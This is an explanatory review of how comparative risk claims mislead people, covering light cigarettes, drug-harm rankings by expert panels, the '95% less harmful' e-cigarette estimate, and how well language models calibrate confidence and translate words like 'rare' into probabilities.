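"Light" cigarettes delivered less tar and nicotine than ordinary ones when a machine smoked them, largely because small holes in the filter mixed air into the smoke. People took bigger or more frequent puffs than the machine, or covered the holes with their fingers, which made up much of the difference in tar. Switching to light cigarettes didn't make smokers healthier, but many believed it did. Kozlowski and colleagues argued in 1998 that this belief may have kept some of them smoking.

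The comparison accurately described the machine's results but not the risk to smokers. Byron, Lazard and Brewer (2022), in *Is a cigarette brand with fewer chemicals safer?*, found that people still infer differences in risk from differences in chemicals. American law requires the FDA to publish the quantities of harmful chemicals in each cigarette brand in a way that doesn't mislead the public. Byron and colleagues showed people two invented brands side by side, one with generally higher quantities than the other. A toxicologist had confirmed that the differences were too small to matter for health.

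In a national sample of 1,440 adults and teenagers, between 65% and 75% of those who saw how the brands differed wrongly thought the one with more chemicals was more likely to harm them. The figure was lowest for a checklist of which chemicals each brand contained and highest for coloured circles that marked the quantities as "safe", "risky" or "dangerous", so categorical labels did not reduce the mistake. Only 1% of people who saw no quantities made it, but they had been given no reason to prefer either brand.

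The error affected what smokers said they would do. Byron and colleagues asked smokers to suppose that their own brand was the one with more chemicals. Between 59% and 79% of those who saw the differences said they would switch to the other brand to reduce their chance of harm, compared with 13% of those who saw no quantities.

The participants' mistake was understandable. It is usually reasonable to think that a product containing less poison is less poisonous, and people expect anyone who gives them information to have a reason for it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that the format of the quantities caused little misunderstanding when people saw only one brand. Showing brands side by side made it easier to judge a difference that didn't matter, although the same layout had helped students judge CD players in Hsee's experiment.

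Giving a baseline does not fix this, because some participants already had exact quantities of each chemical in micrograms. They lacked information about how those quantities relate to disease. A chatbot that compares the ingredients of two supplements could cause the same mistake, so it should either say how the difference affects the risk or say that nobody knows. Byron and colleagues doubt that a disclaimer would be enough, partly because people who pass the numbers on may leave it out.

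Both of these cases show people believing that something was safer when it wasn't, which is different from hearing "safer" as "safe". The e-cigarette messages described earlier come closer to showing that second mistake, since they also lowered the perceived absolute risk, but that may have corrected an exaggerated fear. To show the mistake, researchers would have to tell people truthfully that one product is safer than another, and then find that they rate the safer product's risk below its real level. An answer can guard against this by giving the safer option's own risk, or by adding a phrase such as "but neither is harmless".

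### Better at one thing, so better at another

A comparison of how well two drugs work can change what people believe about their risks. In experiments with 1,934 and 5,317 people, print advertisements that compared a drug's effectiveness with that of a named rival also made the drug seem less risky. A claim about effectiveness gives no reason to expect fewer side effects, and more effective treatments often have more of them. For example, a higher dose of a painkiller may relieve more pain but also cause more bleeding.

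People seem to form a general impression that one drug is better, then use that impression to guess whatever they don't know. They lack information about harm, so more figures on effectiveness would not correct this. The obvious fix is to compare the drugs' harms alongside their benefits, as the drug facts box does. A chatbot that answers "Which of these works better?" should therefore add a line about the risks, even though the user didn't ask about them.

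### Safer than other people

Risk calculators and doctors often tell people how their risk compares with the average. In *If I'm better than average, then I'm ok?*, Fagerlin and colleagues tested the effect of this comparison on 249 women visiting a hospital cafeteria. Each woman imagined having a certain risk of breast cancer and read about a pill that could prevent it. Some learned that their risk was above the average woman's and others that it was below, although the risks were equivalent.

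Women who thought their risk was above average were more likely to say they would take the pill (an average rating of 2.79, compared with 2.23) and to believe that it would reduce their risk significantly (3.15, compared with 2.73). But the pill would help both groups equally. Whether a woman should take it depends on her own risk, how much the pill would lower that risk and what side effects it has, none of which depend on other women's risk.

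The comparison misled these women even though they had been shown their own risk. Fagerlin and colleagues conclude that doctors should reconsider whether to tell patients the average risk. That may go too far, because other experiments on giving the population average have had inconsistent results, and some patients want to know whether their risk is unusual. But an answer about whether to take a drug can leave the average out, or at least give it after the figures that matter for the decision.

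News reports often compare the health risks of Black and White Americans, usually to draw attention to the group at higher risk. In *Social Comparison Framing in Health News and Its Effect on Perceptions*, Bigman (2014) found that such comparisons didn't make the higher-risk group seem more at risk, but consistently made the lower-risk group seem less at risk. In three experiments, Black and White participants read about the risk of sexually transmitted infections or skin cancer, with or without a comparison between the two groups. The statistic for the lower-risk group was the same in both versions.

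A report meant to alarm one group could therefore just reassure the other. Bigman measured how large the risks seemed to people, not whether their estimates were accurate, so some of the reassurance may have corrected an exaggerated fear. The Norwegian snus labels had a similar result. The claim that snus was 90% less damaging made snus seem less harmful but barely changed ratings of smoking. If the pattern also holds for medicines, "A is safer than B" will make people feel better about A without making them more careful with B. A speaker who wants to warn people about B should give B's risk on its own.

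### Can anyone count the failures?

None of these studies shows how often comparisons mislead. Byron and colleagues report an error rate of 65% to 75%, and three-quarters of the women who read the hormone leaflet misunderstood it, but researchers picked these comparisons because they expected them to mislead, so they can't represent comparisons in general. Several of the other experiments can't be used to count errors because their questions have no right answer, such as how to rate asbestos in a school from 1 to 7.

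The failures also differ in what would prevent them. A visible baseline would have corrected much of the misunderstanding in the Michigan survey, and absolute figures for both cancers would have corrected the hormone leaflet. Such figures would have done little for people who compared chemicals in cigarettes, compared themselves with the average woman or mistook a more effective drug for a safer one. An error rate for bare relative risks is therefore weak evidence of how often comparisons that come with absolute figures mislead.

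To properly count how often comparisons mislead, researchers would start with a random sample of the ones people encounter, for example in chatbots' answers to questions about drugs. They would need to establish the true risks, ask people what they believe before and after reading each answer, and record whether their beliefs moved towards or away from the truth. They would also need to test categorical answers to the same questions in the same way, since a comparison that misleads one reader in five is still better than "yes, it's safe" if that answer misleads two in five.

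## Can drugs be ranked by how harmful they are?

To judge whether "X is safer than Y" misleads people, we need to know whether it is true. The painkiller was an easy case because only one serious harm mattered, bleeding, and researchers could count how often it happened. Recreational drugs are harder to compare. Heroin can kill within minutes, smoking usually takes decades to kill, and drinkers also injure other people. Since 2007, panels of experts in several countries have tried to rank such drugs by overall harm. Their results, such as "alcohol is more harmful than heroin", are easy to quote, and a chatbot that compares two drugs may well repeat them.

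### How the method works

Nearly all the panels used multicriteria decision analysis, which scores options on several criteria, weights the criteria and adds up the results. The best-known example is *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), for which experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria at a one-day workshop.

The panel first agrees on a list of harms. The British list had nine kinds of harm to the person taking the drug, including death, dependence and the loss of a job or home, and seven kinds of harm to others, including injury, crime and economic cost.

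The panel then scores the drugs on one criterion at a time. The worst drug gets 100, zero means no harm, and the other drugs get scores in proportion. For example, an American panel gave fentanyl 100 for deaths from a single use and prescription opioids 50, meaning that it judged them half as harmful in that respect.

The worst drug on each criterion scores 100, but the worst drug for the environment does much less damage than the worst drug for overdose deaths. The panel therefore weights the criteria by comparing the step from 0 to 100 on one with the same step on another, which decision analysts call swing weighting. In *An MCDA framework for evaluating and appraising government policy for psychoactive drugs*, Phillips (2017) explains that the group has to consider both how big a difference is and how much they care about it. A European panel decided that the harm alcohol does to families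 mattered four times as much as the crime connected with heroin, so out of 100 points of weight it gave 11.6 to family harm and 2.9 to crime.

The last step is to multiply each score by its weight and add up the results:

overall harm = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the drug's scores on the n criteria, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which add up to 1.

Suppose two panels compare two drugs on three criteria. Drug A often kills by overdose. Drug B rarely does, but it is more addictive and its users injure more people.

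| | Overdose deaths | Dependence | Injury to others | Overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A's scores | 100 | 60 | 20 | |
| Drug B's scores | 30 | 100 | 100 | |
| First panel's weights | 50% | 30% | 20% | A 72, B 65 |
| Second panel's weights | 30% | 30% | 40% | A 56, B 79 |

For the first panel, drug A scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 72. The two panels agree on every fact about both drugs, but the first ranks A as more harmful and the second ranks B as more harmful. If dependence keeps its 30% weight, B ranks as more harmful when the weight on overdose deaths drops below about 45%.

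Changing the weights doesn't always change the order. If drug A scored higher than drug B on all three criteria, it would rank as more harmful whatever weights the panel chose. Some comparisons between drugs are like this, and they are much safer to repeat than those that depend on the weights.

A drug's scores also depend on which other drugs are on the list. Suppose heroin scores 100 for overdose deaths, and the panel then adds fentanyl, which it judges to be twice as bad. Heroin drops to 50 on that criterion, though nothing about heroin has changed. The panel can correct for this by giving overdose deaths more weight, but a reader comparing scores from two rankings can't tell whether it did so.

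### What the panels found

David Nutt, who compared ecstasy with horse riding, led the first of these rankings in 2007. Two groups of British experts rated 20 drugs on nine kinds of harm. Heroin came first, followed by cocaine and barbiturates, and alcohol came fifth (Näslund, Ott and colleagues, 2026, *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*). The home secretary dismissed Nutt as a government adviser in 2009, and he then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, whose members made up most of the panel for the 2010 ranking. According to *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, experts using the new method judged how much each kind of harm mattered as well as how harmful each drug was.

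In 2010 alcohol came first by a wide margin, mostly because of the harm it does to people other than the drinker:

| | Harm to users | Harm to others | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

If only harm to the user counts, crack ranks first, then heroin, then methamphetamine (32), and alcohol drops to fourth. The panel gave 46% of the weight to harm to users and 54% to harm to others. By these figures, alcohol stays first until harm to users gets about 70% of the weight. A government might reasonably give it less than 70%, but someone wondering what a drug will do to them would give it much more. "Alcohol is more harmful than heroin" was therefore a claim about overall harm in Britain, and it would be a bad answer to someone asking which of the two is more dangerous to take.

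Panels in other countries have since repeated the exercise. In the two newest rankings, 17 experts judged 19 drugs in the United States (Broman, 2025), and 20 experts judged 16 drugs in Canada (Crépault, Russell and colleagues, *Drug harms in Canada*, 2026).

| Ranking | Most harmful overall, with scores where available | Alcohol's place |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2007 | Heroin, cocaine, barbiturates | 5th |
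| Britain, 2010 | Alcohol (72), heroin (55), crack (54) | 1st |
| Europe, 2015 | Alcohol (72), heroin (55), crack (50) | 1st |
| Australia, 2019 | Alcohol, crystal methamphetamine, heroin | 1st |
| New Zealand, 2023 | Alcohol, methamphetamine, synthetic cannabinoids | 1st |
| United States, 2025 | Fentanyl (90), methamphetamine (84), crack (83) | 5th (73) |
| Canada, 2026 | Alcohol (79), tobacco (45), nonprescription opioids (33) | 1st |

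Each panel adapted the method slightly. The New Zealand panel added spiritual harm and harm across generations to better reflect a Māori world view, and scored each drug for people with typical patterns of use, according to the New Zealand Drug Foundation's *Drug harm ranking study reveals alcohol, methamphetamine are most harmful in NZ*. A separate panel ranked harms to New Zealanders aged 12 to 17. The American panel added withdrawal and legal consequences.

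The rankings agree about some drugs. Magic mushrooms and LSD have been at or near the bottom since 2010, and alcohol has scored above 70 wherever the table gives its score. The sizes of the gaps are much less stable. Phillips treats the British scores as ratios, so that alcohol is three times as harmful as cocaine. Alcohol is only 1.2 times as harmful by the American scores (73 and 60) and about four times as harmful by the Canadian scores (79 and 19). Methamphetamine scored 84 in the United States and 19 in Canada, from panels that met four months apart in 2024. The two countries have different drug problems, but it is hard to believe they differ by that much. A chatbot using these rankings could defend the wording "more harmful to society than" more easily than "three times as harmful as".

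Small differences within a ranking also mean little. Phillips, who ran the American meeting, suggested taking the median whenever members' scores for a drug were within five points either way, because in his experience such differences don't affect the overall results. Methamphetamine, crack and heroin scored within two points of each other. In Canada, cocaine scored a tenth of a point higher than methamphetamine. Some members thought the panel had underestimated how many people use methamphetamine, and a higher estimate would have reversed the order.

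Broman counts the agreement between panels as evidence that the results are valid, but the panels were not independent. They started from much the same list of criteria, and as Näslund and colleagues point out, one senior researcher took part in all five rankings from 2007 to 2023. The American scores correlate with those of the four earlier panels that used the same method at 0.72 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The European and British scores correlate at 0.99, and the European panel gave exactly the British score in 293 of 320 judgements. The organisers had not told its members those scores beforehand, but so many exact matches on a 0 to 100 scale are hard to explain by shared evidence alone.

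Better support comes from a Canadian study that estimated what each drug costs the country in healthcare, lost work and policing. The six most costly drugs matched the panel's top six, in the same order, and alcohol accounted for 40% of the total cost. The panel may have known these estimates, but the estimates are at least based on data about deaths, illness and spending.

### Harm to one person and harm to a country

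The most damaging criticism of the 2010 ranking is that it mixed two quantities. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, distinguish how harmful a drug is to someone who takes it from how much harm it does to society. Cyanide is more harmful than alcohol in the first sense and far less harmful in the second. The simplest way to connect them is

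total harm = harm per user × number of users

Suppose one drug seriously harms 1 in 100 of its ten million users, and another harms 1 in 5 of its 50,000 users. The first harms 100,000 people and the second 10,000. A health minister should worry more about the first drug, but someone choosing between them runs 20 times the risk with the second.

The British panel mostly scored harm to users per person and harm to others for the whole country, then combined the two. Caulkins and colleagues illustrate the effect with tobacco and GHB, a sedative some people take at clubs. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and 50,000 GHB users. The panel judged the two drugs equally harmful to each user, at 37 out of 100. The millions of extra smokers therefore counted only under harm to others, where tobacco scored 17 and GHB 2. Tobacco's overall score was 26 and GHB's was 19, as if smoking did only about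 a third more harm to Britain than GHB.

Later panels have partly accepted this criticism. *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (2019) includes a second analysis that accounts for the number of users. That analysis moved cigarettes from fifth place to second and put cannabis above heroin. The Canadian panel took the number of users into account on every criterion from the start, and Crépault and colleagues state that their scores measure total harm in the population.

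Adjusting for the number of users makes a ranking more useful to a government but less useful to anyone else. Cannabis can do more total harm than heroin in Australia because many more Australians use it, so the adjusted order would badly mislead someone choosing between the two. A drug can also do less harm than others both in total and per user. *Cannabis use and cannabis use disorders and their treatment in the Europe* attributes the modest harm of cannabis, compared with alcohol and tobacco, to fewer regular users and an apparently lower risk of many harms for each of them.

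The American panel's approach is less clear. Some members wanted to score the severity of a harm and the number of people affected as separate criteria. Phillips told them that earlier panels had considered both when defining harm, and the American panel did the same. But Caulkins and colleagues and the Canadian paper, which Phillips co-wrote, both describe the British scores for harm to users as scores per person. So it is unclear how much of fentanyl's score of 90 reflects the danger to each user and how much reflects the number of users.

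### Harms that depend on the law

A drug's harm also depends on how a country regulates it. Caulkins and colleagues point out that the pollution from making methamphetamine comes from small illegal laboratories and would disappear if the drug were legal. Police and prison costs also depend on the law. Alcohol, by contrast, does so much harm partly because shops can sell it to nearly any adult. Rolles and Measham, whom Crépault and colleagues quote, call drug harm "pharmacology translated through a complex prism of social, behavioral, and environmental variables".

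Setting drug laws by harm scores is circular when the scores include harms caused by the laws. Banning a drug gives its users criminal records, which raises its harm score, and the higher score then looks like a reason for the ban. The American panel made legal consequences a separate criterion, which lets readers see how much they add to the score, but it still counted them as harms of the drug.

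Broman compares the American scores with US drug law, which sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. The correlation between a drug's score and the strictness of its schedule was −0.26, so drugs in stricter schedules did not tend to score higher. Magic mushrooms, for example, scored 3 and are in the strictest schedule. Broman takes this as evidence that American policy doesn't match what experts know. That may be true, but Caulkins and colleagues had already argued that such a mismatch doesn't show that a law is wrong. A government has to compare the harm a drug does when banned with the harm it would do when legal, and a ranking made under today's laws measures only one of these. Somebody could accept that alcohol is the most harmful drug in Canada and still oppose banning it, because a ban would be very hard to enforce on millions of drinkers.

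Phillips and Nutt later tried to answer this objection by scoring policies instead of drugs. Eighteen people compared absolute prohibition, decriminalisation, state control and a free market on 27 criteria at two meetings in 2015 and 2016. State control scored best for alcohol, cannabis and heroin. This is the right comparison for a government, but it depends even more on judgement, because most of the policies were hypothetical and nobody had data on their effects. Phillips asked whether the group had a "reformist bias".

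### Drugs in combination

The panels scored each drug as if people took it alone, but many people combine drugs. More than 60% of deaths from opioid poisoning in Canada also involve another substance, and alcohol makes an opioid overdose more likely. Both of the newest rankings list scoring drugs separately as a limitation. The Canadian panel partly addressed this by scoring "nonprescription opioids" as dealers sell them, often contaminated with sedatives, rather than pure fentanyl.

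Scoring drug combinations properly would take a lot of work. Twenty drugs make 190 pairs, so a panel with 16 criteria would have to agree on 3,040 scores instead of 320, even without considering doses or mixtures of three drugs. The TripSit chart of drug combinations is simpler because it covers only the danger to the user, not crime or cost.

For governments, it also matters whether one drug can be made into another. In the British ranking, crack scored 54 and powder cocaine 27. A ban on every drug scoring above 40 would have covered crack but not powder cocaine, which, as Caulkins and colleagues note, is easy to turn into crack.

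### Who chooses the experts and the weights?

Evidence can show how many people a drug kills, but it can't show how many burglaries are as bad as one death. The Canadian pharmacologist Harold Kalant argued in 2010 that any ranking of drugs needs value judgements of this kind, and that scientists have no special authority to make them. Politicians may have a better idea of what the public values.

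Panels weight the criteria differently. Crime had 10.2% of the weight in the British ranking and 2.9% in the European one, the largest difference for any criterion. Panels also don't represent the public. The organisers of the American panel invited 45 people, partly through their own contacts, and 17 came. Three of them had experience of problem drug use, but all three were professionals in recovery.

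The usual reply is to vary the weights and see whether the order changes. In the American ranking, the weight on deaths from a single use could nearly double, from 8.1 to 15, before the top four drugs changed places, and fentanyl stayed first even with that weight at zero. This is good evidence that no single weight decided the result. Varying one weight at a time doesn't show whether the order would change if several weights changed together, or if different people had given the scores.

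Two German studies come closer to such a test, because they used questionnaires instead of a meeting. For *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, 101 addiction doctors rated the drugs and 36 doctors set the weights. Alcohol came fourth, after crack, methamphetamine and heroin. Prescription opioids ranked low, perhaps because Germany has not had an opioid crisis like North America's. In *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments*, people who used drugs put heroin, cocaine and amphetamine at the top and alcohol fifth. The researchers suspected that users tended to favour drugs they were attracted to and that doctors tended to favour drugs they used in treatment.

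Asking a language model for its own ranking doesn't solve the problem. In autumn 2023, Näslund and colleagues asked 110 Swedish medical students and ChatGPT-4 to rate 28 drugs by the harm they do to users. Both put heroin, crack and fentanyl at the top, but the students ranked alcohol tenth and ChatGPT ranked it fifth, close to its place in the expert panels' rankings of harm to users. That match doesn't show that ChatGPT was right and the students wrong, because the panels' results are published and widely reported, and the model may have learned its answers from them. If so, its ranking reflected the panels' weights as well as their facts.

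### What a single number loses

Caulkins and colleagues object to adding different harms into one score, as well as to the weights. Heroin kills many people by overdose, but even long use does little damage to the organs. Few people die of a nicotine overdose, but smoking kills hundreds of thousands through cancer and heart disease. A scientist could devise one scale on which heroin is worse and another on which tobacco is worse, but policymakers would learn more from these descriptions of each drug's harms than from either scale.

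Adding also fails when one harm makes another worse. Suppose a panel scores three substances on dependence and on damage to health, with equal weights:

| | Dependence | Damage | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't stop taking it, but it is harmless | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| It is deadly, but nobody wants it | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| It is fairly addictive and fairly damaging | 50 | 50 | 50 |

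All three get the same total, but only the third is likely to become a serious drug problem. To use the comparisons of Caulkins and colleagues, the first is like water and the second like arsenic. Dependence matters mainly because it keeps people taking something that hurts them. Multiplying the two scores would give the first two substances zero and the third a high score. More complicated formulas like that exist, but panels would find it harder to agree on the numbers to put into them.

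Caulkins and colleagues would replace the ranking with a table they call a harm matrix. Each drug would have a row and each kind of harm would have a column, with no total. A drug would have more than one row if its circumstances vary, such as one for street heroin and one for prescribed heroin.

Nutt replied that his 2007 scale "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful", according to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). Governments already place each drug on a single scale when they classify it, and he was offering them a better one. Other researchers supported him. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall thought that any country that based its policy on these scales, despite their flaws, would make a "quantum leap of progress". Ingeborg Rossow argued that publishing how much harm legal and illegal drugs cause might help correct the public's belief that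 alcohol is the smaller problem.

This is a fair defence against people who would rather ignore the evidence, but a weaker one against those who would publish the harm matrix instead. A panel has to fill in every cell of the matrix before it can apply any weights, so anyone who can publish a ranking can publish the matrix too. The ranking's 20 totals are easier to remember than the matrix's 320 judgements, but Caulkins and colleagues say that if people find several dimensions hard to grasp, researchers should help them.

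### Policy and personal choice

Caulkins and colleagues accept that a single score can help one person decide which drug to try. Most of their objections are to using it to make laws. The objections have different force in the two cases:

| Objection | Ranking used to make laws | Ranking used for one person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| It mixes total harm with harm per user | Defeats it, unless the panel counts users throughout | Defeats the overall score, but not a score for harm to users alone |
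| Some harms come from the law | Defeats it | Does little damage, since the person has to live with today's law and today's supply |
| It leaves out combinations | Weakens it | Defeats it for anyone who will mix drugs |
| A few experts chose the weights | Defeats it wherever other reasonable weights reverse the order | The same |
| One number covers many harms | Defeats it wherever the drugs do different kinds of harm | The same |

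The last two objections apply to both uses, except when one drug is worse than another on every kind of harm that matters. The first objection also rules out both uses of the 2010 British totals, but it can be remedied for each. A government's ranking should count all the users and an individual's should count only one, so no single ranking can serve both.

The rankings are also harder for a person to use than for a government, because the panels scored an average user who takes the drug in the most common way, and few people who ask a question are average. Two glasses of wine carry far less risk than two bottles of vodka, but the rankings count both as alcohol. For one evening's decision, the dose, the setting and the person's health may matter more than the drug's rank.

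### Toxic dose and usual dose

Toxicologists have another way to compare drugs, which needs no panel and no weights. The margin of exposure is a toxic dose divided by the dose people usually take:

margin of exposure = toxic dose ÷ usual intake

A drug with a margin of 2 becomes toxic at twice the usual dose, and a drug with a margin of 1,000 leaves much more room for error. A higher number is therefore safer. Crépault and colleagues cite work by Dirk Lachenmeier and Jürgen Rehm, who calculated these margins in 2015 and found alcohol riskier than most illegal drugs. (Rehm later served on the Canadian panel.)

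Lachenmeier and Rehm estimated the toxic doses mainly from the amounts that kill laboratory animals. They calculated margins below 10 for individual users of alcohol, nicotine, cocaine and heroin, and classed these drugs as high risk. When they spread each drug's consumption over the whole population, only alcohol's margin stayed below 10. The margin for tobacco was below 100, and the margin for cannabis was above 10,000.

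The two sets of results differ because the population figures again confuse how dangerous a drug is with how many people take it. Suppose a drug is toxic at 100 milligrams and its users take 50. Their margin of exposure is 2, which is very dangerous. If only one person in 1,000 takes the drug, the average intake across the population is 0.05 milligrams and the margin is 2,000. The drug looks a thousand times safer, though it is just as dangerous to the people who take it. A chatbot that quoted the population figure for heroin to someone about to inject it would make the drug seem far safer for them than it is.

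The method doesn't rely on the panel's judgement, but it also simplifies, in a different way. Lachenmeier and Rehm used a threshold for alcohol of 531 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which for a 70-kilogram adult is about 37 grams, or less than three American drinks. That amount doesn't kill the average adult, so the margins are more useful for ranking drugs than for measuring anyone's chance of dying.

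More importantly, a lethal dose in an animal doesn't account for dependence, infections from shared needles, unknown purity, other drugs taken at the same time or injury to other people. It is also a poor measure of slow harms. Smoking kills mostly through other substances inhaled with nicotine over decades, so nicotine's toxic dose has little bearing on those deaths. The margin of exposure is most useful for comparing the danger of a single overdose, which is one column of the harm matrix.

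### "95% less harmful"

The most influential score these methods have produced is the one for e-cigarettes. In 2013 Nutt, Phillips and ten other experts used multicriteria decision analysis to compare the harms of 12 nicotine products, from cigarettes to patches, on 14 criteria. They published the results in 2014. Cigarettes scored 100, small cigars 64, pipes 21 and e-cigarettes about 4. No other product scored more than 15.

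Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, announced in 2015 that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than smoking. The panel's ranking was one of the agency's main sources. The Royal College of Physicians stated in 2016 that the long-term harm of vaping was unlikely to exceed 5% of the harm of smoking. By then the number was part of the case for advising English smokers to switch.

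*The Lancet* criticised the agency in an editorial soon after the announcement, calling the foundation for the figure "extraordinarily flimsy". The panel had admitted in its paper that it lacked hard evidence for most of the products on most of the criteria, and one of the paper's authors had advised an e-cigarette distributor. In 2020 Thomas Eissenberg and colleagues wrote that the estimate was out of date, because newer devices were more powerful and researchers had learned more about the effects of vaping.

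The score behind "95% less harmful" combined deaths and illness with harms to other people, using the panel's weights. Even if every judgement behind it was sound, it doesn't mean that e-cigarettes cause 95% fewer deaths, as most smokers would assume. The remaining risk could also be large, because smoking eventually kills about half of the people who never give it up. If vaping killed 5% as many, it would kill about one lifelong user in 40. That would be a great improvement for a smoker but a serious risk for a teenager who would otherwise use nothing. Nobody knows whether the true figure is close to that, because too few people have vaped for long enough.

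The newest American ranking came from the same kind of exercise but gives a very different ratio. Tobacco scored 35 and e-cigarettes 25, which makes e-cigarettes 29% less harmful. Broman notes that the difference is small and reports that the panel thought e-cigarettes were slightly worse than tobacco for dependence. The panel considered how many people use each product, but that should have widened the gap, since fewer American adults vape than smoke. The Australian panel, however, had put e-cigarettes among its three least harmful products.

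E-cigarettes don't burn tobacco, and smokers who switch to them completely have much lower levels of several cancer-causing chemicals in their bodies. That evidence is a better basis for calling vaping "less harmful" than any panel's score, and the American result isn't a good reason to tell smokers that vaping is nearly as bad as smoking. But 95% and 29% can't both be measurements of the same thing, and the gap between them shows how much such a number depends on who is on the panel and which harms they count.

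English official advice has moved in the same direction without abandoning the number. A 2018 review for Public Health England defended "at least 95% less harmful" as a good way to communicate a large difference, but added that this didn't mean e-cigarettes were safe. The next review, in 2022, still described the figure as broadly accurate over the short and medium term, but suggested that it might now be better to say that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking. It also warned that vaping is not risk-free, particularly for people who have never smoked.

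The newer wording is easier to defend, but it may persuade fewer smokers. In the Norwegian experiment on snus, "90% less damaging" changed people's views far more than "less damaging" did. A speaker who wants the effect of a number can still honestly cite the 2013 panel's figure by calling it the panel's judgement, though smokers may then reasonably give it less weight.

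## Do AI systems' words match the size and certainty of the risk?

Readers have to supply their own number for a phrase like "a small fraction of the risks", and for most of the words that chatbots use for risk. Suppose a chatbot says that a serious stomach bleed from the painkiller is "unlikely". It may have the wrong figure for the risk and sound too sure of it. Or it may have the right figure, 2 in 1,000, but use a word that makes the reader think of 1 in 5.

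Researchers test for these mistakes separately. They check confidence against accuracy by asking a model questions with known answers, asking how sure it is of each reply, and comparing that with how often it is right. They check words against probabilities by giving the model a number and seeing which word it picks, or giving it a word and seeing which number it picks. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it could choose the right word for a risk of 2 in 1,000 when the true risk is ten times higher.

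### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the example of answers with a confidence of 45%, which should be right 45 times out of 100. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a chatbot answers 100 questions about drug safety and states one of three levels of confidence each time:

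| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each level:

ECE = (50 × 15 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 0) ÷ 100 = 10.5 percentage points

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the total, while a right one adds 0.0025. This chatbot's Brier score is 0.205, and a chatbot that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25.

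The chatbot got 73 questions right in all. If it had said "73% sure" every time, its ECE would have been zero, but its confidence would have been no help in deciding which answers to check. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, avoid relying on ECE for this reason. The Brier score reflects a little of this difference. It would be 0.197 for the chatbot that always said 73%, and a slightly better 0.191 for one that said 80%, 70% and 60% in the three rows of the table. Researchers also use a separate measure, the AUC, for how well a chatbot's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5.

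Language models tend to be overconfident. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth tested GPT-4.1-mini on medical questions (*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, 2025). The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points (its expected calibration error, or ECE). Its AUC was 0.71, which means that a randomly chosen correct answer had about a 71% chance of receiving higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

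Steyvers and colleagues then trained the model to state its confidence more accurately. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the answers matched. They looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right, and trained the model to give that figure as its confidence. The lookup was important because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times in a row. When they skipped it, the model stayed much more overconfident.

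The training questions covered general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, but the ECE on medical questions also fell, to 18 points, and the AUC rose to 0.75. The model's answers were no more accurate than before. It had just become somewhat better at indicating which ones to doubt. (GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, so the size of its errors is a poor guide to the newest chatbots.)

A chatbot's confidence in an answer is separate from the size of the drug's risk. It can assign 95% confidence to an estimate that the risk is 2 in 1,000, and someone deciding whether to take the drug could use both numbers.

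### "Common" and "rare"

European drug regulators have tried to solve the problem of vague words by giving some of them fixed meanings. In product information that follows EMA templates, a "common" side effect is one that affects at least 1 in 100 people but fewer than 1 in 10. Each step down to "uncommon", "rare" and "very rare" divides the limits by ten or more.

Few readers know these definitions. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, later put the same words to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and required a single number for each:

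| Word | Official range | People's average | Averages of the four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 42% to 80% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 59% | 16.5% to 65.5% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 18% | 9.5% to 15% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10% | 1.6% to 6% |

People's average estimate for "rare" is at least 100 times the official meaning. Individual estimates also varied widely, from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so someone could think that a "rare" side effect is more likely than a "common" one.

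The painkiller's risk of 2 in 1,000 is officially "uncommon", which the average reader would take to mean about 18%, nearly 90 times the true risk. The baseline risk of 1 in 1,000 is also "uncommon". Each middle category covers a tenfold range, so a drug can double a risk, or even multiply it by nine, without changing the word. The words also don't distinguish harm caused by the drug from harm that would have happened anyway. EMA's template for cancer drugs includes a statement that some events counted in trials may have other causes, such as the disease.

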